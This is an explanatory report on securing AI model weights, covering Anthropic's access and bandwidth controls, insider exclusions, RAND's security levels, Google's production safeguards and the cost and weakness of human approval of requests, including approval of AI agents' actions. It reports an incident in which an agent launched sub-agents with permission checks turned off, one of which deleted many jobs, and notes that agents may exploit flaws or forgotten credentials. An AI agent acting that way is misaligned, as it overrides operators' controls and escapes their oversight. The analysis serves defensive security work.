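Two-party control was one of more than 100 new controls. Google's staff would recognize many of them, including hardware keys, session timeouts, device health checks and context-aware access. The October 2024 plan also proposed restricting devices that miss critical updates until someone patches them, much as BeyondCorp lowers a laptop's trust tier.

Anthropic also introduced software allowlisting, which lets an employee's computer run only approved programs. This should stop an engineer from accidentally installing a program that steals session cookies. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block less sophisticated malware. An attacker who finds a flaw in an approved program can exploit it without installing another one.

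Anthropic considered its limits on outbound bandwidth more unusual. They take advantage of the fact that model weights are very large. The shortest time in which a thief can copy them is

*t* = *S* / *B*

Here *S* is the size of the weights and *B* is the rate at which data can leave. The February 2026 report describes the weights as several terabytes. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. At the slower rate, security staff would have a good chance of noticing and blocking the transfer.

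In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. Anthropic expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had also required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

Bandwidth limits don't protect secrets that fit in a small file. The 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google could have passed through the slower connection in the example within minutes. The limits also have to allow legitimate transfers, such as sending a new model to the data centers that will run it, and an attacker could try to hide a theft among them.

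Anthropic acknowledged gaps in some controls. Its list of continuing work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of whether staff closed exceptions on time. It gave no number, so bypasses could have been rare emergency measures or something engineers used every week. The admission is still useful, because Google's accounts of BeyondCorp were optimistic about exceptions for years before Gonçalves described how long they had lasted.

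### Who the protections leave out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect model weights from criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists, most employees, and government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover government programs that specifically target Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten other groups with similar resources.

It also excludes some of the company's own staff. Anthropic defines a "basic" insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process weights. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

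Everyone who can use the four-step process is therefore a sophisticated insider, and the standard doesn't cover weight theft by such insiders. Two-party control may still make theft harder for them, since they need a colleague's approval. It more reliably limits what an outsider can do with one employee's account.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month that it introduced the protections. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the company's reasons in its record of past changes:

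- The weapons risk depends on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for getting past the filters than through theft.
- Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk.
- The other danger that called for ASL-3 security was that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

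The first reason is plausible for the models of that time. The second is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights, and many people could then run the model without safeguards. Having few possible thieves makes such a leak less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would do.

When Anthropic announced the protections, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, the protections still did not cover them. The company wrote that stopping such insiders, or government attackers using previously unknown methods, would take more investment in security than it had yet made. In 2025, it had instead argued that the risk did not warrant the protection.

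### Weights in other companies' data centers

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers run copies of the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders and approval for access. Anthropic can set these conditions in a contract, but the partners operate the data centers.

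Critics argue that this leaves a large gap. The standard is supposed to protect against corporate spies, and all three partners develop their own AI models. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff could get unlimited physical access to the machines and alter the records of who had been there. Few computers can protect their data from a skilled team in those conditions. The critics don't think such a theft is likely, but they point out that Anthropic's policy made no exception for it.

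The wording also caused confusion about who counts as an insider. A data center technician has access to "systems that process model weights" in an everyday sense, so thousands of people at other companies might meet the definition of a sophisticated insider. Critics thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic employees replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections to cloud data centers without exception. One said he understood the exclusion to mean people with authorized access to the weights. On that reading, the standard is still meant to stop a technician who has physical access to a machine but no permission to open the weights. He believed the company was well protected against such people, but he wasn't responsible for checking the partners' security.

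Others pointed to the design of the machines. Amazon says its system gives no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data, and outside testers found no gaps in that claim. The critics answered that attackers with long physical access have repeatedly broken hardware designed to resist them. These attacks are a good reason to doubt any absolute promise, but they don't show that someone could take a whole model from a working data center unnoticed. The partners' detailed controls aren't public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

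### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. It stopped listing the controls that each future safety level would require, because it had found such lists too rigid, and began to publish regular risk reports and a list of security goals. The first of these reports named ten notable controls on weights. Besides those already described, they included:

- **Approved devices:** Only computers that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights.
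- **Hourly logins:** People with privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour. If this ends the old session, a stolen session lasts an hour at most.
- **Storage limits:** The cloud systems refuse to write weights to storage outside the company's control.
- **Location checks:** Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks, even if the login is valid.

The last control depends on where a request comes from, but Anthropic uses location only as a reason to refuse access. A request from an approved network still has to pass the other checks, whereas the old privileged network let a laptop in because of its location.

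ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the next report, found the same ten controls. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of them but removed these from the public version without identifying which six. Hiding a weakness from attackers is reasonable, but it means that the public list describes how the controls should work more than how well they do.

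Anthropic had also begun a larger effort in April. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their usual work only after meeting strict targets, and most had done so by early summer.

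Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company didn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the change. Some evidently still had it almost a year after Anthropic introduced two-party control, perhaps for people and programs that maintain the machines. Counting only approved access requests would miss these accounts.

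An incident in the August report shows how an agent can get around controls on people. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

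Anthropic thought the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but had no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The employee had given a program access to a sensitive system without anyone approving each step, though nothing was stolen.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published process resembles Anthropic's. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, through which staff request access to sensitive systems. Access to storage for model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI keeps that storage off the public internet and lets its research systems connect only to a fixed list of outside addresses.

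AccessManager also used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to suggest a narrow permission that matched the employee's request, and a person had to check the suggestion. This addresses a common problem in large companies, where employees who can't work out which permission they need ask for a broad one.

OpenAI has said that YubiKeys are standard for its staff. It did not say in its 2024 account whether employees must touch the key for each request for weights, as Anthropic's employees do. If they only use the key to log in, an attacker who took over an open session might be able to submit a request without anyone touching the key again.

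OpenAI's best-known requirement for hardware keys applies to customers who are individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives security specialists access to more capable or less restricted models. Sources give start dates for the requirement ranging from June to September 2026. Members send questions to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive answers, so a thief who took over an account could misuse the model until OpenAI closed the account, but couldn't download the weights.

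An incident at Anthropic illustrates the difference between using a model and having its weights. In April 2026 the company learned that contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors could not use the model afterwards.

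Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends stronger protection for weights as models become more dangerous, with the strictest security target for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't describe how employees get access to the weights. DeepMind can obviously build on Google's experience with BeyondCorp, but BeyondCorp's rules for opening ordinary internal applications aren't evidence of how the company protects the weights of its Gemini models.

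### RAND's five security levels

Google DeepMind's targets refer to a scale from RAND, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attack that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
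| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels describe results, so a company can't reach one just by buying security keys. Keys help at every level because even a government may try phishing first. But an attacker with a year and $10 million can also bribe an employee, break into a supplier or find an unknown flaw in the software. At the higher levels, a company has to assume that attackers will sometimes get past the login, and it has to limit what they can do next.

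Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. They also advised companies to harden the interfaces to a model so that people and programs can run it without being able to extract the weights. Anthropic's plan for research tools that don't require direct access to the weights followed the same idea.

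Level 5 would require much greater changes. "Securing AI Model Weights" proposed measures including completely isolated networks for work with weights, physical limits on the data that can leave, and special hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights. It concluded that companies could not yet reach this level and would probably need help from national security agencies.

### Where the companies stand

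Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's level 3, but RAND includes insiders at that level, and Anthropic excludes the insiders with the most opportunity to steal weights. Other companies publish too little for a comparison.

Level 4 appears out of reach for now. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic stated in August 2026 that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or governments using new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic has some reason to say that its competitors are no better, but less reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

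Anthropic also expected the problem to get harder. Companies keep adding computing sites with uneven security, and attackers are getting more capable. As companies vet customers more strictly and make it harder to imitate a model from its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommended that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 before models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams. For automated research, it also recommended controls on every insider, including a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. These recommendations go well beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone. It argues that if one careful company paused to meet them, less careful companies would set the pace of development.

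Anthropic has started to test what stricter isolation would involve. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and postponed the first stage of the project from May to September. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security. Most of the effort went into running real workloads there to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, but Anthropic has not published the results.

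The prototype did not include equally strong physical security. Anthropic has since added goals for protecting its own data centers, part of a list of improvements it aims to mostly complete by July 2027. It also plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. This is easier than isolating research, because a system that only answers questions needs far fewer connections than researchers who are constantly changing the model.

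## Which of Google's lessons carry over to access to model weights?

Phishing-resistant logins, device checks, trial runs before enforcement and expiring exceptions all carry over to model weights, though an AI lab should apply some of them more strictly than Google did. BeyondCorp's main attraction, that it made work easier, carries over less well, because approval by a second person adds a step, whereas a security key replaced a slower login step.

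Google's controls on its production systems, the computers that run its public services, are a closer precedent because they also added work. Google reduced that work by building tools that carry out a task without giving anyone raw access.

### The controls that carry over

Researchers with access to model weights are as easy to phish as other employees, so security keys are just as useful for them. The lab also has to remove one-time codes and other fallback logins from their accounts.

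Device checks for access to weights should drop BeyondCorp's grace periods for minor faults. Those grace periods make sense when the alternative is to interrupt thousands of people. But if a lab blocks 10 researchers for an hour while they install a patch, it loses only 10 hours of work, which is worth it to protect a model.

A lab can also copy Google's practice of testing new network rules in logging mode to find out which jobs they would break. Google's threshold measured disruption rather than safety, so it allowed for a small share of connections that broke the rules. A single one of those could carry a complete copy of the weights, so the lab should examine each one before allowing it. The lab should also expect more surprises than Google had, because a month of traffic may not show what next month's research project will need.

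Google's handling of exceptions is only partly worth copying, because many lasted far longer than planned and full-time staff could grant themselves one. An exception that exposes weights should expire on schedule even if its replacement isn't ready, and nobody should be able to approve their own exception.

### Why weights are a harder case

Because a lab can't take back copied weights, it needs to know the chance that anyone ever succeeds. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of causing a loss, independently of each other, the chance of at least one loss is

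1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) described how the risk of accidental outages at Google grows with the number of engineers. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a chance of less than 1.4%, but 1,400 engineers have a chance of more than 75%. If each researcher's access to model weights had the same 0.1% chance of leading to a theft, a figure chosen only for illustration, a lab would face a 9.5% chance of theft with 100 researchers and a 1% chance with 10.

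The person making the request may also be the thief, and an insider like Linwei Ding can pass BeyondCorp's checks every day.

### How Google controls access to its production systems

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, once had standing permission to change those services and access their data. A project called Zero Touch Prod set out to end this by requiring that every change to production come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited emergency route.

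Google described the resulting controls, which it calls No Persons, in *How Google protects its production services* (2024):

- An engineer who wants access has to give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person.
- Engineers are only eligible for powerful roles. They have to request membership each time, and it typically lasts less than a day.
- Engineers send commands to a safe proxy, a program that accepts only a defined set of them. It runs harmless commands immediately and holds risky ones for approval.
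- Google regularly reviews these requests to find tools that would make them unnecessary.

At the strictest level, which covers services such as identity management, nobody can get in alone, even during an emergency. Google makes one exception, for when it has locked itself out. It stores the login keys for that situation offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything people do with them.

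Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) follows a command through one of these proxies. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy instead of connecting to the server.
2. The proxy logs the command and checks that the engineer is in the administrators' group.
3. Because the command is risky, the proxy waits for a lead administrator to approve it.
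4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The server refuses direct connections except in emergencies, so the engineer can't go around the proxy.

A lab could use the same arrangement when a researcher wants to know how a model answers 10,000 questions. The researcher submits the questions, and the proxy runs the model and returns the answers without releasing the weights. If the proxy accepts any program the researcher writes, that program could read the weights and return them disguised as results, so the proxy has to limit which tasks it accepts and how much data it returns.

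A narrow interface also helps the person approving the request. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explained in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the same book, that an approver can be much more confident about a single well-defined action than about a broad grant of access. Once an engineer opens a general command line, even a full recording of the session may be hard to audit.

#### How well did it work?

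In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) described their own team's experience. The team uses full automation where it can, then a tool that guides a person through the task, then a single command that a colleague approves. It bypasses all three only in an emergency. After the team began enforcing this order, its use of colleague-approved commands fell by half from the year before. Nobody on the team had standing access that they could use alone.

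This is encouraging evidence that engineers can work under such rules, but it comes from one team and doesn't include the number of requests. Some engineers may have put off work they would otherwise have done. Google's book also says that engineers may resist proxies because they want to connect directly.

Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered, and that this would have saved Google much more than the project cost. A lab can't use the 13% figure to estimate how many thefts similar controls would prevent, because it mainly reflects mistakes by honest people.

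Google could also exempt some experiments from its controls, an option many AI labs lack. Its production controls include a check that software comes from reviewed code, which can slow early development. Google lets experiments that involve no sensitive data run on separate machines without this check. At an AI lab, the experiment may be on the weights themselves, so researchers need freedom to experiment where the controls should be strictest.

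### What would approval cost?

Suppose 100 researchers each make five requests a day that involve weights. These numbers are invented, but they show what determines the cost. The total time spent, in hours a day, is

*T* = *n* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *m* / 60

Here *n* is the number of researchers, *r* is the number of requests each makes, *s* is the share of those requests that an interface can serve without releasing the weights, and *m* is the number of minutes people spend on each remaining request.

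If each of the group's 500 daily requests required a two-second touch of a security key, the whole group would spend about 17 minutes a day on it. Requiring a second person's approval would take 100 hours a day, or an hour per researcher, if the researcher spends four minutes explaining each request and the approver spends eight minutes stopping work, reading it and deciding.

If the interface serves nine requests in ten, only 50 need approval. The total falls to 10 hours, or six minutes per researcher.

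| Change to the example | Hours a day without the interface | Hours a day with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Each approval takes 2 minutes in total | 17 | 1.7 |
| Each researcher makes 20 requests | 400 | 40 |
| The interface serves only half of requests | 100 | 50 |
| The interface serves 99% of requests | 100 | 1 |

Two minutes may be realistic for a simple request. Beekley estimated that approval for a command to redirect traffic during an incident "takes a minute". But an approver who spends one minute on an unfamiliar research job probably hasn't checked much.

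The lab could also let one approval cover a researcher's work for a whole day. That would cut the time approvals take to 20 hours without any new interface. But the approver would be agreeing to actions nobody had described yet, and an attacker who took over the account could use the approval for the rest of the day.

Whether the interface saves time overall depends on the size of the group. If it took 2,000 hours to build, 100 researchers would save that much time in about 22 working days, while a team of five would need 444, nearly two years. Beekley and Bird's team similarly kept a manual process with approval for replacing some of its credentials, because automating it would have saved only a couple of hours a year.

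For weights, the small team might still want the interface because fewer people would handle the raw files. The time calculation doesn't include that benefit or the time researchers spend waiting for approval. If approvers take half an hour to respond, the 50 remaining requests add 25 hours of delay a day, though researchers can do other work in the meantime.

### Do approvers examine what they approve?

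If 10 approvers shared the 500 requests, each would get 50 a day, or five with the interface. Research on AI coding agents, which often ask permission before they act, suggests that approvers would be more careful with fewer requests.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. The website Hyrax reported that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

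Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. But independent researchers have also found that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because respondents were judging themselves.

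In the same survey, about 77% of respondents were more careful with an agent's requests to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. This is better news for two-party control, because it suggests people may examine a request for raw weights properly if they don't also have to approve dozens of harmless ones.

Even a careful approver needs enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear, for example when a routine-looking command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

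Sometimes the danger isn't visible in any one request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agents that work in several steps. Suppose one approver lets a researcher copy weights to a test machine, and the next day another approver opens that machine to an outside supplier. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but together they give the supplier access to the weights.

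People also approve things they fully understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

Another group could set rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They mostly told the assistant to ask them each time, and then said yes. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have been happy to buy the $25 airport lounge pass. But an approver at a lab could also agree to a request because it seems helpful, without checking whether the task requires it.

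#### When a second person checks

These experiments tested people who were supervising their own assistants and wanted the work done. In two-party control, the approver is a colleague with less to gain from the work, so code review and hospital medicine are closer comparisons.

Salerno and colleagues summarized two findings on code review. Engineers merged AI-assisted code faster than code written only by people, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Separate eye-tracking research found that developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. These are signs of weak scrutiny, though faster approval could also mean the code needed less correction.

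Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Usually the first nurse's work influenced the second nurse, and the checks did not significantly reduce errors. In children's units, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that the second signature was "performative at best". One nurse asked why the whole process was necessary when the dose hadn't changed in three shifts.

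Other evidence is more favorable. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, or 29%, when two nurses checked. The researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered to patients. Nurses are also looking for honest mistakes, whereas someone who wants to steal weights can prepare a convincing explanation.

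### Is two-party control worth having?

The best argument for two-party control is that it doesn't depend entirely on approvers reading requests carefully. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that an attacker has to compromise a second person or write a request that looks legitimate, and either attempt risks detection. An approver who gets an odd request at 3 a.m. might phone the colleague who supposedly sent it. The request also leaves a record, which could discourage a dishonest employee.

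Even weak scrutiny can add up when a thief needs several approvals. Suppose an approver stops 13.6% of malicious requests, the rate in Anthropic's test. A thief would then get a single approval 86% of the time, but 10 out of 10 only 23% of the time. A lab could therefore make sure that no single approval covers a complete copy of the weights. The calculation is optimistic because it treats each decision as independent, whereas someone who has already approved nine similar requests will probably approve the tenth.

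The argument against requiring approval is that it may add a lot of work and little protection. With 500 requests a day, the lab in the example would spend 100 hours on approvals, and approvers would get used to saying yes. Each person might also rely on the other to notice a problem.

Some approvers will notice a problem and still say nothing, because it's awkward to refuse a manager or a senior engineer. Barrett and colleagues warned that a system has little value if people don't feel able to refuse. They suggested letting approvers raise concerns with a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

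An attacker might also take over the approver's computer. If every employee has the same kind of managed laptop, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into others. Barrett and colleagues therefore proposed that the requester also confirm very risky actions on a specially secured phone. This protects against an attacker who has compromised many laptops, but a dishonest employee can confirm their own request, so the lab still needs a second person to approve it.

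On this evidence, two-party control is worth having for requests that expose raw weights, as long as the lab keeps such requests rare. It is a poor way to supervise routine work. Approvers should see the exact action and compare it with the original task, much as a second nurse should check the doctor's order directly instead of repeating the first nurse's check.

The lab should also measure how well approvers screen requests. It could occasionally submit a realistic request that they ought to refuse, and record how many refuse it. Google tests BeyondCorp similarly, by feeding it invented device records with known correct answers.

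### Automated jobs can't touch a key

When a program sends a new model to a data center overnight, nobody is there to touch a security key. The easiest solution is to give the program an API key that works for a year. But anyone who copies that API key can use it without phishing an employee, so the lab has created a way around its own security keys.

This is already a common mistake with AI agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) reports that people often give agents their own logins or long-lived credentials, which may end up unprotected in settings files and logs. If an agent uses a person's login, the company also can't tell whether the person or the agent took an action.

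Software could imitate the touch, but that would defeat its purpose. Beekley and Bird's team had an automated test that required someone to press a physical button, similar to the one on a YubiKey. While they considered a virtual button, a person pressed the real one, which added a couple of minutes to the release.

#### Giving programs their own identity

Google's solution for its own services is to give each program an identity that depends on what it is and where it runs. Google calls this approach BeyondProd. Just as BeyondCorp doesn't trust a laptop because of its network, BeyondProd doesn't trust a program because of its address in the data center. Applied to a program that needs model weights, it would work like this:

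1. The machine checks its system software as it starts. It can unlock its own credential only if the check succeeds.
2. Before the program runs, Google's systems confirm that it came from reviewed code. They then give it a credential of its own.
3. The program presents this credential to the storage system, which checks whether a program with that identity may read the weights.
4. If the program is working for a person, it also forwards a short-lived ticket that identifies them. The storage system checks that person's permission too.

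The fourth step matters because a trusted program could otherwise read weights for someone who has no right to them.

Programs can renew their credentials without help from staff, so a company can make those credentials expire quickly. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes certificates for people that lasted 20 hours and certificates for programs that Google reissued about every two days.

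Even 20 hours is long enough to steal a model over a fast connection. If the lab limited outgoing data to ten megabits per second, a thief could take only 90 gigabytes in that time, less than 5% of the two terabytes in the earlier example. Expiring credentials and bandwidth limits therefore protect weights much better together than separately. They still don't stop an intruder who controls the machine running the program, since that machine will keep receiving new credentials.

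Labs can build similar protection from existing standards. NIST recommends SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities, and OAuth, which can issue tokens that expire quickly and allow only certain actions. Another standard, DPoP, ties a token to a private key, much as Device Bound Session Credentials do for a browser's cookies.

#### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent is harder to restrict than an ordinary automated job. A lab can limit an overnight transfer to one folder and one destination because the transfer does the same thing every time. An agent chooses its own steps, and NIST warns that it may exploit a flaw or use a forgotten credential to reach its goal.

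Standards for agents are still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the industry how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to link its identity to the person who approves its actions. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, they received more than 600 formal responses, but NIST's demonstration project was still only a plan in November. The FIDO Alliance's work on credentials for agents is also at an early stage.

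Having a person approve every step isn't a good substitute. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to an employee's phone until the employee taps "approve" to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps asking for permission gets people into the same habit.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an alternative in which users approve a plan instead of each step. Hyrax reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users therefore seem to read the plans, though they may reject many for being unhelpful rather than unsafe.

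The lab then has to make sure the agent follows the plan. Suppose a researcher approves a two-hour evaluation of a model. The agent could receive a credential that works only with the evaluation interface and expires after two hours. If the agent tries to open the weights, the storage system denies the request, whatever the agent's reason.

If a task requires raw weights, the agent can prepare the request, but two people should approve it with their own security keys. A proxy should then run exactly the command they approved, so the agent can't substitute a different one. The agent never holds either key, and each touch of a key still shows that a person was there.
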